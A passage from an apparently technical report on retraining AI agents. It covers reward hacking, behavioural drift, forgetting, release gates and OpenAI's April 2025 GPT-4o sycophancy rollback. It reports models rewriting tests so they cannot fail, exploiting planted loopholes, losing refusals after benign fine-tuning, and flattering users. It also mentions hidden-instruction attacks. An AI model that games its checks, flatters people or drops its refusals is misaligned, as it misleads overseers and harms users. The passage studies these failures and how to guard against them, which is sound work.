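The 95% confidence intervals, 0.1–2.6% for V3 and 10.0–18.5% for R1-Zero, are far apart, so the difference is probably not due to chance. But the two models differ in everything that followed their initial training. Reinforcement learning may have taught R1-Zero to exploit loopholes, or supervised examples may have taught V3 to avoid them. Thaman therefore calls the comparison observational.

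Every model's reward hacking rate rose on harder versions of the tasks with the same loopholes. A successful honest solution took a median of 23 tool calls on the hard versions and 12 on the standard ones. Claude Sonnet 4.5's rate rose from 0% to 1.8%, and R1-Zero's from 13.9% to 22.3%. A low rate on easy tests is therefore weak evidence about how an agent will behave on harder work.

In *Hack-Verifiable Environments*, Roth, Samanta and colleagues (2026) planted loopholes in text games so that they could detect hacking without searching logs. They added a simulated file system that might contain a hidden solution, a bug in the game's rules, or a file that exposed or changed an opponent's instructions. Software recorded each use of a planted loophole. This makes detection reliable, though an agent that opened the solution file while only exploring would also count as a hacker.

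Across 21 games, twelve models used a loophole in 17.2% of trajectories on average. The rate depended heavily on the type of loophole. Claude Sonnet 4.6 read hidden solutions in 1.8% of trajectories but exploited planted bugs in 36%. In a related experiment, explicitly forbidding hacks reduced them but didn't eliminate them.

Roth and colleagues also had three models play ten games of Wordle in a row, with their earlier games still in the context window. Once a model had read the hidden solution, it almost always did so again in later games. The researchers call hacking addictive, but a simpler explanation is that the solution file is hard to find and, once found, its location stays in the context. The weights didn't change during these games, but if developers trained on such sessions, one discovery could supply many rewarded examples of the same hack.

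### Test-rewriting during training

In *From Rebound to Remedy*, Wu and Tang (2026) tracked a reward hack as it emerged during training. They used GRPO to train two small models, Phi-4-mini and Llama-3.2-3B, on programming problems. Code earned a reward of 0.5 for compiling and another 3 for passing all the tests. The models could also rewrite the tests, though nothing in the prompt suggested it.

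Both models went through three phases in all five repetitions:

1. For about ten steps, they often rewrote the tests, but the new tests still checked the code and the code still failed.
2. Until about step 25, they mostly tried to solve the problems, with little success.
3. They then returned to rewriting, this time with tests that couldn't fail, and this soon dominated.

Wu and Tang attribute the return to hacking to a shortage of rewards for honest solutions. When they used easier problems, Phi-4-mini kept solving them honestly, though Llama still went back to rewriting. When they limited how many correct solutions counted in each update, both models returned to hacking sooner.

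GRPO's advantage calculation helps explain why cheating is easy to learn in an environment full of problems that the agent can't solve. Suppose the agent hacks the tests in one of a group of sixteen attempts, and the other fifteen fail with equal rewards. The hack gets an advantage of √15, or about 3.9. If eight of the other attempts solve the problem honestly, the hack and the honest solutions each get an advantage of only about 0.9.

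Reinforcement learning can also widen the gap when the model has no access to the tests. Çağatan and Zhao (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, used simple grid games in which the visible reward differs from a hidden measure of what the designers wanted. Training models of 1.5 to 14 billion parameters on the visible reward widened the gap between the two, because the models settled on a high-reward strategy before finding the intended one. Finer credit assignment and prompts to explore didn't solve this.

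A learned hack may also affect a model's other behaviour. According to Thaman's summary, Taylor and colleagues (2025) found that fine-tuning models on harmless reward hacks led them to hack in new settings and sometimes to behave harmfully in unrelated ones.

### Repairs, hidden checks and judges

The most direct remedy is to correct the reward, as Cursor did twice. This takes little work once someone has found the flaw. Cursor gives no figures for how well either repair worked. Developers who use a reward model can collect new labels on the retrained agent's behaviour and train the reward model again. In simulations with a model as the rater, *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (2025) reports that this reduced over-optimisation, but the benefit began to level off after three rounds.

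A reward model that does better on a fixed test set may not be safer to train against. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) describes reward models that reason before they score. These models did better on validation tests than ones that only gave an answer, but the advantage shrank and often reversed once a policy trained against them.

Another option is to train several reward models and use the lowest score, so that an answer has to satisfy all of them. Eisenstein and colleagues (2023), cited by Aouad and colleagues, conclude that such ensembles mitigate reward hacking but don't eliminate it. Scoring with five reward models takes about five times as much computation as scoring with one. Ensembles help where the models make different mistakes, but if every rater missed the payment to a stranger's card, all five models will probably miss it too.

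The best-supported remedy for environments is to keep the checks out of the agent's reach. Thaman protected the grading files, restricted access to other files, verified each step and randomised intermediate results. Exploits fell from 6.5% to 0.8% of attempts, while task success barely changed (83.2% to 82.8%). The 6.5% is higher than the thirteen models' average of 4.6% on standard tasks, so it presumably covers a different mix. These protections mostly take engineering time, and Thaman expects them to take more as models find subtler exploits.

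Wu and Tang tested what developers can do if a loophole remains open. In one remedy, Claude Haiku 4.5 acted as a judge and penalised attempts that appeared to exploit the tests. Another, called advantage modification, used the model's activations, the numbers it computes while processing text. Wu and Tang compared these activations on pairs of sentences, one describing taking a shortcut and the other not, and used the average difference as a "shortcut direction". During training, they reduced the reward for attempts whose activations pointed further in that direction than the group's average.

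The table shows the results. The researchers measured hacking with the tests open to rewriting, and problem-solving with the tests protected.

| Training | Phi-4-mini hacks | Phi-4-mini solves | Llama hacks | Llama solves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tests protected | 2.5% | 15.2% | 1.9% | 6.8% |
| Tests open, no remedy | 99.9% | 1.2% | 78.9% | 1.9% |
| Tests open, judge | 31.6% | 8.1% | 23.6% | 4.3% |
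| Tests open, advantage modification | 24.9% | 12.0% | 15.1% | 5.1% |

Protecting the tests worked best by a wide margin, and Wu and Tang note that restricting permissions is usually simpler. The other remedies matter for loopholes that nobody has found. Advantage modification multiplies the reward by 1 − 2σ(z), where z is how far an attempt lies above the group's average in the shortcut direction, so every attempt above the average loses its whole reward or more, even if it is honest. Surprisingly, this barely reduced the model's success rate when the tests were protected, with Phi-4-mini solving 15.0% of the problems with advantage modification and 15.2% without it.

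### Limiting how far the policy moves

Gao and colleagues found that the KL penalty had the same effect on true quality in their experiments as stopping training early. At any KL divergence, quality was no better with the penalty than without it, though they warn that other settings might give a different result. The penalty also makes the agent learn less of both good and bad behavior.

A weak penalty does very little to stop an agent from using a loophole. Suppose the reference policy uses a loophole once in 1,000 attempts, and using it raises the reward from 0 to 1. By the formula for the best policy, the retrained agent will use the loophole in 0.3% of attempts when β is 1, in 13% when β is 0.2, and in 96% when β is 0.1. Wu and Tang's models collapsed into hacking with a β of 0.001.

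A small KL divergence doesn't prove that a model is safe. When the legal model in *Better Call Reward* had dropped to 33% accuracy, its logged divergence was only about 0.007. That figure may be an average per token, which training software often reports, and the total for a long answer would then be much larger. Even so, a developer watching the log would have seen little cause for alarm.

Deng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Directional Alignment Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*, limit the direction of the updates instead of their total effect. They first train briefly on clean examples by imitation and find the main directions in which this changes each weight matrix. During reinforcement learning, they replace the gradient G with

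G′ = U Λ Uᵀ G

where the columns of U are the trusted directions and Λ weights them by their importance in the clean training. Any part of the update outside those directions disappears.

They tested this trusted-direction projection on a model with 3 billion weights, using mathematics problems with a planted loophole. The table gives the true reward, measured without the loophole. An epoch is one pass through the training problems.

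| Training | Peak | After one epoch | After two epochs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 0.505 | 0.190 | 0.000 |
| Projection, one direction | 0.522 | 0.516 | 0.514 |
| Projection, five directions | 0.530 | 0.518 | 0.529 |
| Projection, ten directions | 0.541 | 0.532 | 0.510 |

All the runs also had a KL penalty with β at 0.001, which didn't prevent the collapse in ordinary training. The projection clearly delayed it, but the table may overstate the benefit of using five or ten directions, because Deng and colleagues report that those versions remained free of hacking until about step 200, and two epochs come to about 190 steps by the batch sizes they give. Only the version with one direction remained free of hacking for the full 400 steps. The method also needs clean examples and may block useful skills that those examples don't cover. The study is preliminary, used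 one small model, and did not test agents that take many steps.

### Watching behavioural rates

Cursor caught the clarifying questions because it tracked how often Composer made edits. Such monitoring requires only a record of what the agent usually does, so it can catch hacks that nobody predicted. It can also detect small changes. With 10,000 requests per version, a drop in the editing rate from 60% to 58% is nearly three times its standard error.

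Reading the agent's reasoning can help explain a change, but it misses some hacks. Models with visible reasoning gave an explicit rationale for 72% of the exploits Thaman found in them, often presenting the exploit as a sensible way to save time, but gave none for the other 28%.

The refund shop could track how often its agent pays a refund, refuses one, asks for a photograph, hands over to a human and makes an invalid tool call. It should break these rates down by the age of the parcel, because a rise in forbidden refunds could cancel out a fall in legitimate ones and leave the overall rate the same. A rate can also change because customers' requests have changed, so someone at the shop would still have to read a sample of the conversations behind the change to judge whether the agent is hacking.

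## Drift in behaviour and skills

Suppose the shop trains its agent on refunds, with a database check that scores every one correctly. The agent gets better at refunds but worse at tracing lost parcels, and its messages become curt. It has drifted, which means it has changed in ways the check didn't measure. This isn't reward hacking, because the check's scores were correct. Drift happens because the agent uses the same weights for every task, so an update that makes one action more likely in a refund conversation also changes what the agent does elsewhere.

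### How averages hide drift

If retraining raises the success rate by 4 points on 95% of requests and lowers it by 30 points on the other 5%, the overall change is

0.95 × 4 − 0.05 × 30 = +2.3

and the new version looks better. If the 5% are customers reporting stolen cards, the shop probably shouldn't release it.

In *Can RL Improve Generalization of LLM Agents?*, Xi, Guo and colleagues (2026) trained agents in one of five environments at a time and tested them in all five. Training a model with 7 billion weights on BabyAI, a grid-world game, raised its average score by 1.8 points but lowered its score on WebShop, the simulated shop, from 28.6% to 10.3%. Across two model sizes, scores fell in 12 of the 40 tests in environments the agent hadn't trained in.

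### Lost skills

Imitation is more likely than reinforcement learning to damage a model's existing skills. In *Entropy-Adaptive Fine-Tuning* (2026), ordinary supervised training on tool calls cut a model's average score on general benchmarks from 81.1 to 74.8. *RL's Razor* (Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal, 2025) compared supervised fine-tuning with GRPO, a reinforcement-learning method, by training dozens of versions of a 3-billion-weight model on mathematics, science questions and tool use. Among versions that performed equally well on the new task, those trained with GRPO kept nearly the same scores on unrelated benchmarks, while the scores of the supervised ones fell considerably.

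Shenfeld and colleagues' explanation is that on-policy training builds on what the model already does. Suppose the refund agent wrongly pays for late parcels in 80% of attempts, and otherwise refuses in one of three wordings, with probabilities of 12%, 6% and 2%. Reinforcement learning rewards all three refusals equally, so ideally their probabilities rise in proportion, to 60%, 30% and 10%, with a KL divergence from the original model of log 5, or 1.6. If the staff's demonstrations always use the rarest wording, imitation ideally raises that wording to 100%, with a divergence of log 50, or 3.9. Both agents now refuse every time, but the one trained by imitation has moved much further from the original. Shenfeld and colleagues prove for a simplified setting that policy-gradient training converges to the fully successful policy closest to the original model.

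Further tests support this account. Training the model to imitate only its own correct answers caused about as little forgetting as GRPO did, while an off-policy method that also used wrong answers caused about as much as ordinary imitation. The shop could therefore reduce forgetting without full reinforcement learning by letting the agent attempt its tasks and training it on its successes.

Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *RL Forgets! Towards Continual Policy Optimization*, dispute the idea that reinforcement learning is naturally safe from forgetting. They trained a model that handles images and text on five tasks in a row, from medical questions to financial charts. The table gives the model's average accuracy across the tasks, measured just after it learned each one and again after it had learned all five. GSPO is a method related to GRPO, and CPO is the team's own method.

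| Training | Just after each task | At the end |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | 62.8% | 40.3% |
| GRPO | 59.3% | 48.5% |
| GRPO with a KL penalty | 58.7% | 52.2% |
| GSPO | 70.1% | 55.9% |
| CPO | 69.7% | 67.3% |

GRPO lost 11 points where supervised fine-tuning lost 22. *RL's Razor* is therefore right that reinforcement learning forgets less than supervised fine-tuning, but wrong that it forgets very little. These models answered questions and didn't act as agents. Xi and colleagues trained agents in one environment after another and report minimal forgetting of the earlier ones. However, Luo and colleagues argue that old benchmarks make forgetting look mild because the models' original training may have included similar material. This could apply to Xi's results, since most of the environments date from 2022 or earlier.

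An agent can also gain and lose skills within a single training run. In *Agentic-OPD*, Bian, Gong and colleagues (2026) saved 100 checkpoints while training a search agent with GRPO. The last checkpoint answered 2,808 of the held-out questions correctly, while 4,553 questions were each answered correctly by at least three checkpoints. The gap overstates the loss, because an agent that can barely answer a question will get it right at three checkpoints out of 100 largely by luck. But older checkpoints can still hold useful skills. In separate training runs, Bian and colleagues used them to improve the best checkpoint.

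A skill that a model loses in training may still be recoverable. Goedel-Prover-V2, a model for formal mathematics, lost its ability to use tools after training on 1.8 million mathematical examples followed by reinforcement learning. *Awakening the Sleeping Agent* (2026) reports that a small amount of tool-use data, all of it from mathematics, restored much of the model's general tool use, so the heavy training had apparently suppressed the skill without erasing it.

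### What KL divergence reveals

Shenfeld and colleagues also found that the best predictor of forgetting was the KL divergence between the original and retrained models on the new task, averaged over the original model's answers instead of the retrained model's. It explained 96% of the variation in forgetting in a toy image task and 71% in their language models. In the toy task, the size of the change in the weights explained at most 58%. Developers can compute the divergence without any data from old tasks, and a sudden rise is a good reason to stop training and test the model.

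A low average divergence between the original and retrained agents is weak evidence that nothing has gone wrong. Suppose one conversation in 1,000 involves an impostor, and retraining takes the agent from refusing impostors 99% of the time to refusing them 1% of the time. The divergence in those conversations is 4.5, which adds only 0.0045 to the overall average. Now suppose the agent used to choose evenly between two greetings and now picks one of them 60% of the time. That harmless change adds 0.02, over four times as much. If the training tasks include no impostors, the change in how the agent treats them adds nothing to the average measured on those tasks.

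Luo and colleagues make the general point that divergence on the current task tracks forgetting only when old and new tasks are similar. They derive a guarantee from divergence on the old tasks:

loss of reward ≤ B √(H · D / 2)

where B is the range of possible rewards, H is the maximum length of an answer in tokens, and D is the average divergence per token. With B at 1, answers of up to 1,000 tokens and a D of just 0.0001, the formula still allows a loss of 22 points. Other measures of distance have the same weakness. In a small experiment in *Post-Training is About States, Not Tokens* (2026), supervised fine-tuning and on-policy distillation moved a model almost equally far (0.01093 and 0.01092), but the first kept 83% of its earlier performance and the second 95%.

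### Weakened refusals

Harmless training can make an agent more willing to do harm. Hahm, Min and colleagues (2025), in *Unintended Misalignment from Agentic Fine-Tuning*, trained models by imitation on ordinary web tasks, with nothing dangerous in the data, and then asked them to carry out harmful ones:

| Model | Harmless tasks completed | Harmful tasks completed | Harmful tasks refused |
|---|---|---|---|
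| Llama-3.1-8B | 2.4% → 22.4% | 23.8% → 61.9% | 31.8% → 7.9% |
| GLM-4-9B | 5.5% → 17.0% | 27.0% → 54.0% | 3.2% → 4.8% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 3.0% → 7.3% | 14.3% → 57.1% | 3.2% → 12.7% |

Only Llama refused harmful web tasks less often after training, although Hahm and colleagues describe a loss of safety in every model. Qwen refused more often and still completed four times as many harmful tasks as before, so much of the rise probably comes from greater skill at using websites. Refusals fell in all five models trained to write code, though for GPT-4o-mini only from 40.1% to 37.0%.

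For Llama, the cause seems to lie in the first words of a reply. Before training, every refusal on the web tasks began with "I cannot". The training examples all begin by doing the task, so the trained model gave such openings a much higher probability and seldom began a refusal. When Hahm and colleagues forced each reply to begin with "I can't", the agent refused every harmful web task, but its success on harmless ones fell from 22.4% to 10.3%. Their remedy, PING, automatically searches for a gentler opening and does not change the model's weights. It raised refusals by an average of 68 points on web tasks and lowered success on harmless tasks by about 2 points.

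The effect also appears in a larger model. In *Filtering Harmful Actions Isn't Enough* (2026), supervised training on harmless tool use raised Llama 3.3 70B's rate of leaking information in a test scenario from 4.6% to 15.5%. The effect was narrow, since the same model showed no scheming in other tests before or after the training.

Agents that learn from their own attempts can also become less safe. Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *Your Agent May Misevolve*, tested models that had trained on tasks they set themselves. Safety scores fell for every model, although some weren't agents. For two coding models, the scores fell gradually over 200 training steps. An agent that operates a computer stopped refusing harmful instructions and began to click on phishing sites it had avoided before. Extra safety training raised one model's rate of safe answers only from 59.5% to 62.8%, still below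 its original level.

Larger models may be less prone to drift. *Robust Policy Optimization to Prevent Catastrophic Forgetting* (2026) trained models on school mathematics and found that safety and helpfulness scores fell as KL divergence grew, but fell less in larger models.

### Shifts in manner

An agent trained to imitate demonstrations learns their style as well as their content. If the employee who handles late parcels best also writes very short messages, the agent learns to do both. *Learning Style, Forgetting Semantics* (2026) uses a simple mathematical model to show that imitation can cause forgetting even when every example is correct, because fitting the examples' style shifts the boundary between right and wrong answers. In the same model, reinforcement learning doesn't change style if it averages over all possible prompts, but with finite batches, style drifts slightly by chance.

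Real agents change their manner more than that. In one of Xi and colleagues' runs, an agent trained on BabyAI went from 10.8 turns per attempt to 4.2, and from 625 tokens to 161. This efficiency is welcome in a game, but in a refund conversation, a similarly shortened reply could leave out why the shop refused, and a database check wouldn't detect the omission.

The order of training also matters. *Advancing General-Purpose Reasoning Models with Modular Gradient Surgery* (2026) reports that reinforcement learning on mathematics after chat training sharply reduced chat performance, while the reverse order reduced mathematics performance less. This is a reason to train on ratings of real conversations last. But chat scores reflect both the manner and the content of responses, and there is little direct evidence on how an agent's tone changes.

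### When agent, experience and simulator change together

Shao and colleagues ran a customer-service agent through 100 simulated conversations, storing each one with the customer's rating for the agent to use later. Its behaviour was stable for about fifty conversations. It then granted an unreasonable refund, received a high rating, and inferred from its records that refunds bring good ratings. By the sixtieth conversation, it had become much less safe. Because its weights never changed, the operator could have fixed the agent by deleting a record. Retraining it on the later conversations first would have built the habit into the weights.

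Stored experience can also do harm by standing still while the agent improves. Muhtar, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Complementary RL*, gave an agent short written lessons from past attempts while it trained. A second model, the extractor, wrote the lessons. In one version the extractor stayed fixed. In the other it trained too, earning a reward when its lessons led to success. The scores are out of 1:

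| Training | MiniHack (a dungeon game) | WebShop | ALFWorld |
|---|---|---|---|
| No lessons | 0.68 | 0.81 | 0.72 |
| Fixed extractor | 0.41 | 0.67 | 0.69 |
| Extractor trained with the agent | 0.78 | 0.87 | 0.82 |

The agent performed worse with lessons from the fixed extractor than with no lessons. Removing them at test time lowered its scores further, so the poor guidance had already affected what it learned. Muhtar and colleagues attribute the harm to a growing mismatch between the lessons and the agent. They also found lessons from one environment appearing in another, which may explain part of the harm. Even with a trained extractor, the agent came to depend on the lessons unless half of its practice attempts were made without them.

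A language-model simulator can create a similar feedback loop if it draws examples from the agent's own simulated attempts, as DreamGym's does. Suppose the simulated shop grants refunds without an order number, which the real shop never does. The agent learns to skip the order number, more of these refunds enter the simulator's examples, and every score inside the loop improves. The real shop can detect the problem only by comparing the simulator's predictions with its own new records.

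### Remedies and what they cost

**Mixing in earlier data.** The simplest protection against forgetting is to keep training on the old tasks. *A Quantitative Characterization of Forgetting in Post-Training* (2026) analyses a model whose behaviour is a blend of old and new. In this analysis, supervised training gives the old behaviour a weight equal to its share of the data, so it ends at 10% if 10% of the examples are old and disappears if none are. A real agent can often tell from the request which behaviour is needed, so it can learn the new behaviour without giving up as much of the old. Mixing in old data lengthens training, and the shop must still have the data. If privacy rules or a supplier's secrecy prevent that, the shop can write new requests and train on the old checkpoint's answers.

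**Anchoring to the reference policy.** A KL penalty on the current task reduced forgetting in the table above, but Luo and colleagues found no consistent benefit across model sizes, and it made new tasks harder to learn. *On-Policy Replay for Continual Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) and Luo and colleagues both bound forgetting by the divergence on old prompts, so those prompts are a better place to apply the penalty. Doing so requires storing them and running the old model on them. CPO avoids both steps by penalising further changes to the weights that moved most during earlier tasks. It retained far more of what the model had learned than competing methods did, with little overhead, but the only evidence so far comes from its developers' experiments on image-and-text models.

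**Training small added matrices.** In low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, developers freeze each large weight matrix W and train two thin matrices, B and A, whose product is added to W. If W is 4,096 by 4,096, thin matrices of width 16 contain about 131,000 numbers in total, compared with 16.8 million in W. Removing them restores the original model exactly. However, LoRA limits how much the agent can learn, and the agent may still forget a lot. Shenfeld and colleagues sometimes saw forgetting after only small changes to the weights.

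**Merging checkpoints.** Averaging the weights of the old and new versions requires no training, and developers can try several proportions in an afternoon. But Bian and colleagues warn that merging can erase each checkpoint's strengths. They instead use old checkpoints as teachers. They pick the one that solves most of what the current agent gets wrong, and distil from it only on the agent's failed attempts at problems where that teacher does better. This raised average accuracy on search questions by 2.6 to 7.4 points in three models. The method requires saving every checkpoint, running the teachers and generating many attempts that go unused.

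**Refreshing simulators.** Suppose each round of retraining adds one point of error to a simulator that learns only from simulated records. After twenty rounds, it is 20 points off. If real records then remove a fifth of the accumulated error each round, the error levels off at 4 points. Real errors won't add up so neatly, but the example shows why a modest, regular supply of real data works better than one large correction. The drawback is that the real data must be collected and anonymised.

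Restarting from an older checkpoint undoes every change to the weights since it was saved, including the good ones. Developers should restore the memory and simulator from the same date, or the agent may relearn its bad habits from them. They also have to change something in the training, because the same data and reward would probably cause the same drift.

### Which changes the shop wants

Retraining is supposed to change the agent, so a developer who resists all drift will also block improvements. If the original agent refused many legitimate refunds, for example, the shop would want refusals to fall. Even the best anchoring method can't distinguish this improvement from a loss of caution, because it only measures distance from the original agent.

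A written behaviour specification helps because it sets the standard before anyone sees the results. OpenAI's Model Spec is a public example for general models. The refund shop's version might require the agent to identify every customer, refuse refunds after thirty days and give the reason for each refusal. It might leave greetings and message length up to the agent. If refusals then fall, developers can check whether the rules justify the change, and they can ignore a new greeting.

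The specification won't cover every change in behaviour. Suppose the retrained agent stops asking for photographs of damaged goods worth less than $10. The specification may not mention photographs, and the change may save everyone time or invite fraud. Someone at the shop has to decide whether to keep the change, and write the decision down before the next round of training. Otherwise the retrained agent becomes the reference policy with its new habit included, and the KL penalty will discourage the next agent from departing from it.

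## Tests before release and the decision to release

Before fully releasing a retrained checkpoint, a team can put it through six checks: fixed tasks, known failures, safety tests, hands-on use by experts, a small A/B test and a staged release. The A/B test and staged release come last because they expose customers to the new version. Cursor fits its checks into a cycle of about five hours, but a team that retrains every few months can take longer.

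### Fixed tasks

At the first release gate, the old and new versions of the agent attempt the same tasks with the same prompt and tools, and each attempt starts from a fresh copy of the practice database. This comparison can detect a change in ordinary skill, such as a decline in tracing lost parcels, but it misses anything the tasks don't cover or the scoring doesn't measure.

Say there are 500 tasks, with one attempt at each. The new version solves 40 that the old one failed, and fails 25 that the old one solved. The gain is 15 tasks, or 3.0 points. The two versions had the same result on the other 435 tasks, so the uncertainty comes almost entirely from the 65 on which they differ:

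standard error = √(40 + 25 − (40 − 25)²/500) / 500 ≈ 0.016

Multiplying the standard error by 1.96 gives a margin of about ±3.1 points, so the 95% interval runs from −0.1 to 6.1. The new version is probably better, but the shop can't quite rule out that the two are equally good. If they were, a split at least as uneven as 40 to 25 would occur about 8% of the time.

Comparing the versions task by task is worth the effort because it narrows the interval. If the shop knew only that the old version solved 300 tasks and the new one 315, the interval would be about ±6.0 percentage points. The shop would need 2,000 tasks to halve the paired interval.

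This result makes it unlikely that the new version is more than one point worse, but it doesn't prove that the new version is better. That is enough to justify a release if the shop only wanted to guard against a larger drop, which is a sensible standard for a candidate that fixes a serious fault. The shop should choose the standard before it sees the scores. With twenty independent measures, each with a 5% chance of a false alarm, there is a 64% chance that at least one will appear to have changed when none has.

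Someone should also read the 25 lost tasks, since an overall gain can hide a serious loss. Some of the losses will be due to chance, because an agent can solve a task on one attempt and fail it on the next. If the old version has an 80% chance of solving each of 100 tasks, and always or never solves the rest, two runs of that version will give different results on about 32 tasks. Repeating the 65 tasks several times with both versions helps separate real losses from bad luck.

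### Succeeding every time

Repeated runs also matter because customers need the agent to be reliable. Researchers often report whether an agent solved a task at least once in several attempts, which suits a programmer who can pick the attempt that works. The refund customer gets one attempt, and the next customer with the same request gets another. For eight independent attempts at a task, the two measures are very different:

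| Success rate per attempt | At least one success in eight | Eight successes in eight |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 99.6% | 0.4% |
| 80% | over 99.9% | 16.8% |
| 90% | over 99.9% | 43.0% |
| 99% | over 99.9% | 92.3% |

The average success rate doesn't show how consistently an agent succeeds at the same task. One agent might succeed 90% of the time on every task, while another always solves 90% of the tasks and never solves the rest. Both average 90%, but if each task is attempted eight times, the first agent succeeds every time on only 43% of tasks, and the second does so on 90%. The second agent is much easier to release, because the shop can have a human handle the tasks it always fails.

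To estimate the chance of k successes in a row from n attempts with c successes, developers can calculate

C(c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k attempts from n. If an agent succeeds in six of eight attempts, the estimated chance that four attempts all succeed is 15/70, or 21%. Simply raising the observed 75% to the fourth power gives 32%, which is too optimistic on average. Extra attempts can't replace extra tasks, however. Five attempts at each of 100 tasks reveal how steady the agent is on those tasks, but say less about its performance on new ones than a single attempt at each of 500.

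### Keeping the tests apart from the training

These figures mean little if the test uses the same simulator, checker or reward model as the training. Training tends to teach the agent to exploit their faults, and a test with the same faults will count the results as improvements. Suppose the old version really solves 72% of tasks and the new one 70%, but on another 15% the new version pays the wrong card and the checker misses the error. A test with that checker shows a rise from 72% to 85%, while a separately written checker that compares card numbers shows a fall to 70%.

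Likewise, an agent that has practised on one simulated customer may have adapted to that customer's habits, such as always giving the order number at the first request. The shop can test the agent with a different model playing the customer, and with opening messages from real conversations that it kept out of training. A reward model used in training is the worst choice of judge, because the agent has already been trained to score well on it. Separate checkers for training and testing can still share a fault if one developer misread the refund rules and wrote both, so a second person should write the test checker.

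The tasks also become less reliable as a test once the shop has used them to choose a checkpoint. If the shop compares twenty equally good checkpoints and picks the highest scorer, that checkpoint's score will typically be about four points too high, assuming independent errors with a standard error of 2.2 points. The shop should therefore retest the chosen checkpoint on tasks it didn't use to make the choice.

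### Known failures and safety tests

The second gate contains a test for every serious fault the shop has had, including the payment to a stranger's card, the duplicate refund and the forbidden refund on a forty-five-day-old parcel. Cursor could add one for the broken tool calls that Composer learned to make. Such tests can detect when an old fault returns, which is a real risk after retraining, but they can't detect a new one. They also need fresh details each time, because the agent may learn the test cases if they get into its training data.

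If the shop runs fifty cases four times each, an agent that handles each case correctly 99% of the time has only a 13% chance of passing all 200 runs. A rule of no failures makes sense for serious errors, such as paying a stranger, but much less sense for minor ones, such as forgetting to apologize.

The third gate tests what the agent does when someone tries to misuse it. The testers might pose as another customer, ask for a stranger's address, or hide an instruction in a product review that the agent will read. The shop needs these tests because even training on harmless data can weaken an agent's refusals. The testers should give the agent its real tools, since a model may refuse a request in conversation but carry it out when acting as an agent. The tests can detect weaknesses to the attacks that the testers thought of, but may miss others.

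A clean result is less reassuring than it looks. If the agent fails at a true rate p, the chance of no failure in n independent runs is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% and solving for p gives

p ≈ 3/n

so 300 runs without a wrong payment leave a rate of up to about 1% possible. For a shop with 10,000 refund conversations a month, that would be 100 wrong payments. Lowering the limit to one in 10,000 takes 30,000 clean runs.

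Those runs must also be independent and resemble real use. Replaying ten scripts 3,000 times each mostly tests ten situations. The limit doesn't hold if customers bring a different mix of requests, or if evaluation awareness makes the agent behave better in tests than in service. For very rare failures, developers may have to forecast the rate instead of measuring it directly.

### Experts, customers and gradual release

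At the fourth gate, people who know the agent well spend time using it. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) calls this "vibe checks" and describes the testers as experienced model designers who have absorbed the company's Model Spec. They can notice changes that nobody wrote a test for, such as an agent starting to sound impatient. A tester who holds sixty conversations has a 95% chance of seeing a fault that occurs in 5% of conversations, but only a 6% chance of seeing one that occurs in 0.1%.

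A tester's unease is hard to weigh against a table of good scores, but the developer can measure whether it is justified. If a tester thinks the refusals have become curt, for example, several raters can compare 200 pairs of refusals from the old and new versions without knowing which is which. This takes a few days and gives the people deciding on the release better evidence than an impression.

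The fifth gate is an A/B test on a small, random share of customers. It measures how real customers respond, including whether they come back with the same problem or ask for a human. With 10,000 customers in each group and about 80% of problems resolved, the difference between the groups has a standard error of about 0.6 percentage points, so a one-point difference could be due to chance. The test is poor at detecting harm that customers can't see or that appears after the test ends, such as late disputes.

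Finally, the shop releases the new version in stages, for example to 5% of customers, then 25%, then everyone. This can detect faults that appear only with heavy traffic or unusual requests, and it limits the damage they do. Suppose the shop handles 20,000 conversations a day, and the agent wrongly pays $40 in one of every 200. Over three days, these errors would cost $12,000 at full release and $600 at 5%.

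Rollback means putting the previous checkpoint back into service, along with its prompt, tools and stored memory. This restores the agent's earlier behaviour but does not recover money already lost.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI had nearly all of these gates in place when it released an update to GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, that made it flatter users and agree with them too readily. The updated model also validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive actions. OpenAI published a detailed account a week later.

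The update combined several changes, meant partly to make better use of feedback, memory and fresh data. Each had looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it alone. One added a reward signal from users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that the changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting the flattery. It calls this an early assessment and didn't publish an experiment that isolated the cause. It also saw cases in which ChatGPT's memory of a user made the flattery worse, but had no evidence that memory did so generally.

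The tests before release gave little warning. Scores on the fixed evaluations were generally good, and the small group of users in the A/B test seemed to like the new version. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but they did not explicitly mention flattery, and some worried more about changes in tone and style. OpenAI had discussed the risk of such flattery, known as sycophancy, for some time and was researching related problems such as emotional reliance, but none of its release tests measured sycophancy. Its safety tests mostly covered harm by malicious users. It used its hallucination and deception tests mainly to track progress and did not let them block a launch.

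OpenAI released the model because its measurements were good, despite its testers' unease, and now says that this was the wrong decision.

The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and reached everyone the next day. By Sunday, user feedback and internal monitoring had made the problem clear. Late that night, OpenAI changed the system prompt, the standing instructions that ChatGPT receives, to reduce the harm quickly. On Monday it began a full rollback, which took about 24 hours. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's first statement on the affair, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

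The A/B test failed because its measures included thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, the same kind of signal that OpenAI had just added to the reward. An update that trained the model to win approval was likely to do well on such a test. OpenAI's account mentions this only indirectly. The company blamed too much attention to short-term feedback and promised to give more weight to users' long-term satisfaction, which is much harder to measure in a short test.

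OpenAI also said that hallucination, deception, unreliability and personality problems could now block a launch, even if the evidence was only qualitative and the A/B results were good. It began adding sycophancy tests to its release process and planned to have volunteers try some updates early. It had not announced the April update in advance because it expected the effects to be subtle. It promised to announce even subtle updates in future, along with their known limitations.

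This update was to a chatbot, and the harm came from what it told people, but the same sequence could happen with an agent. A refund agent trained on thumbs-up ratings could learn to give forbidden refunds for late parcels, and customers in an A/B test would be delighted. An agent's mistakes can also be harder to undo than a chatbot's flattery. The shop could detect its problem more easily than OpenAI could, because refunds leave a record that a few lines of code can check, while identifying sycophancy takes judgement, but someone has to write that check before the release.

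### GPT-6.1 Astra

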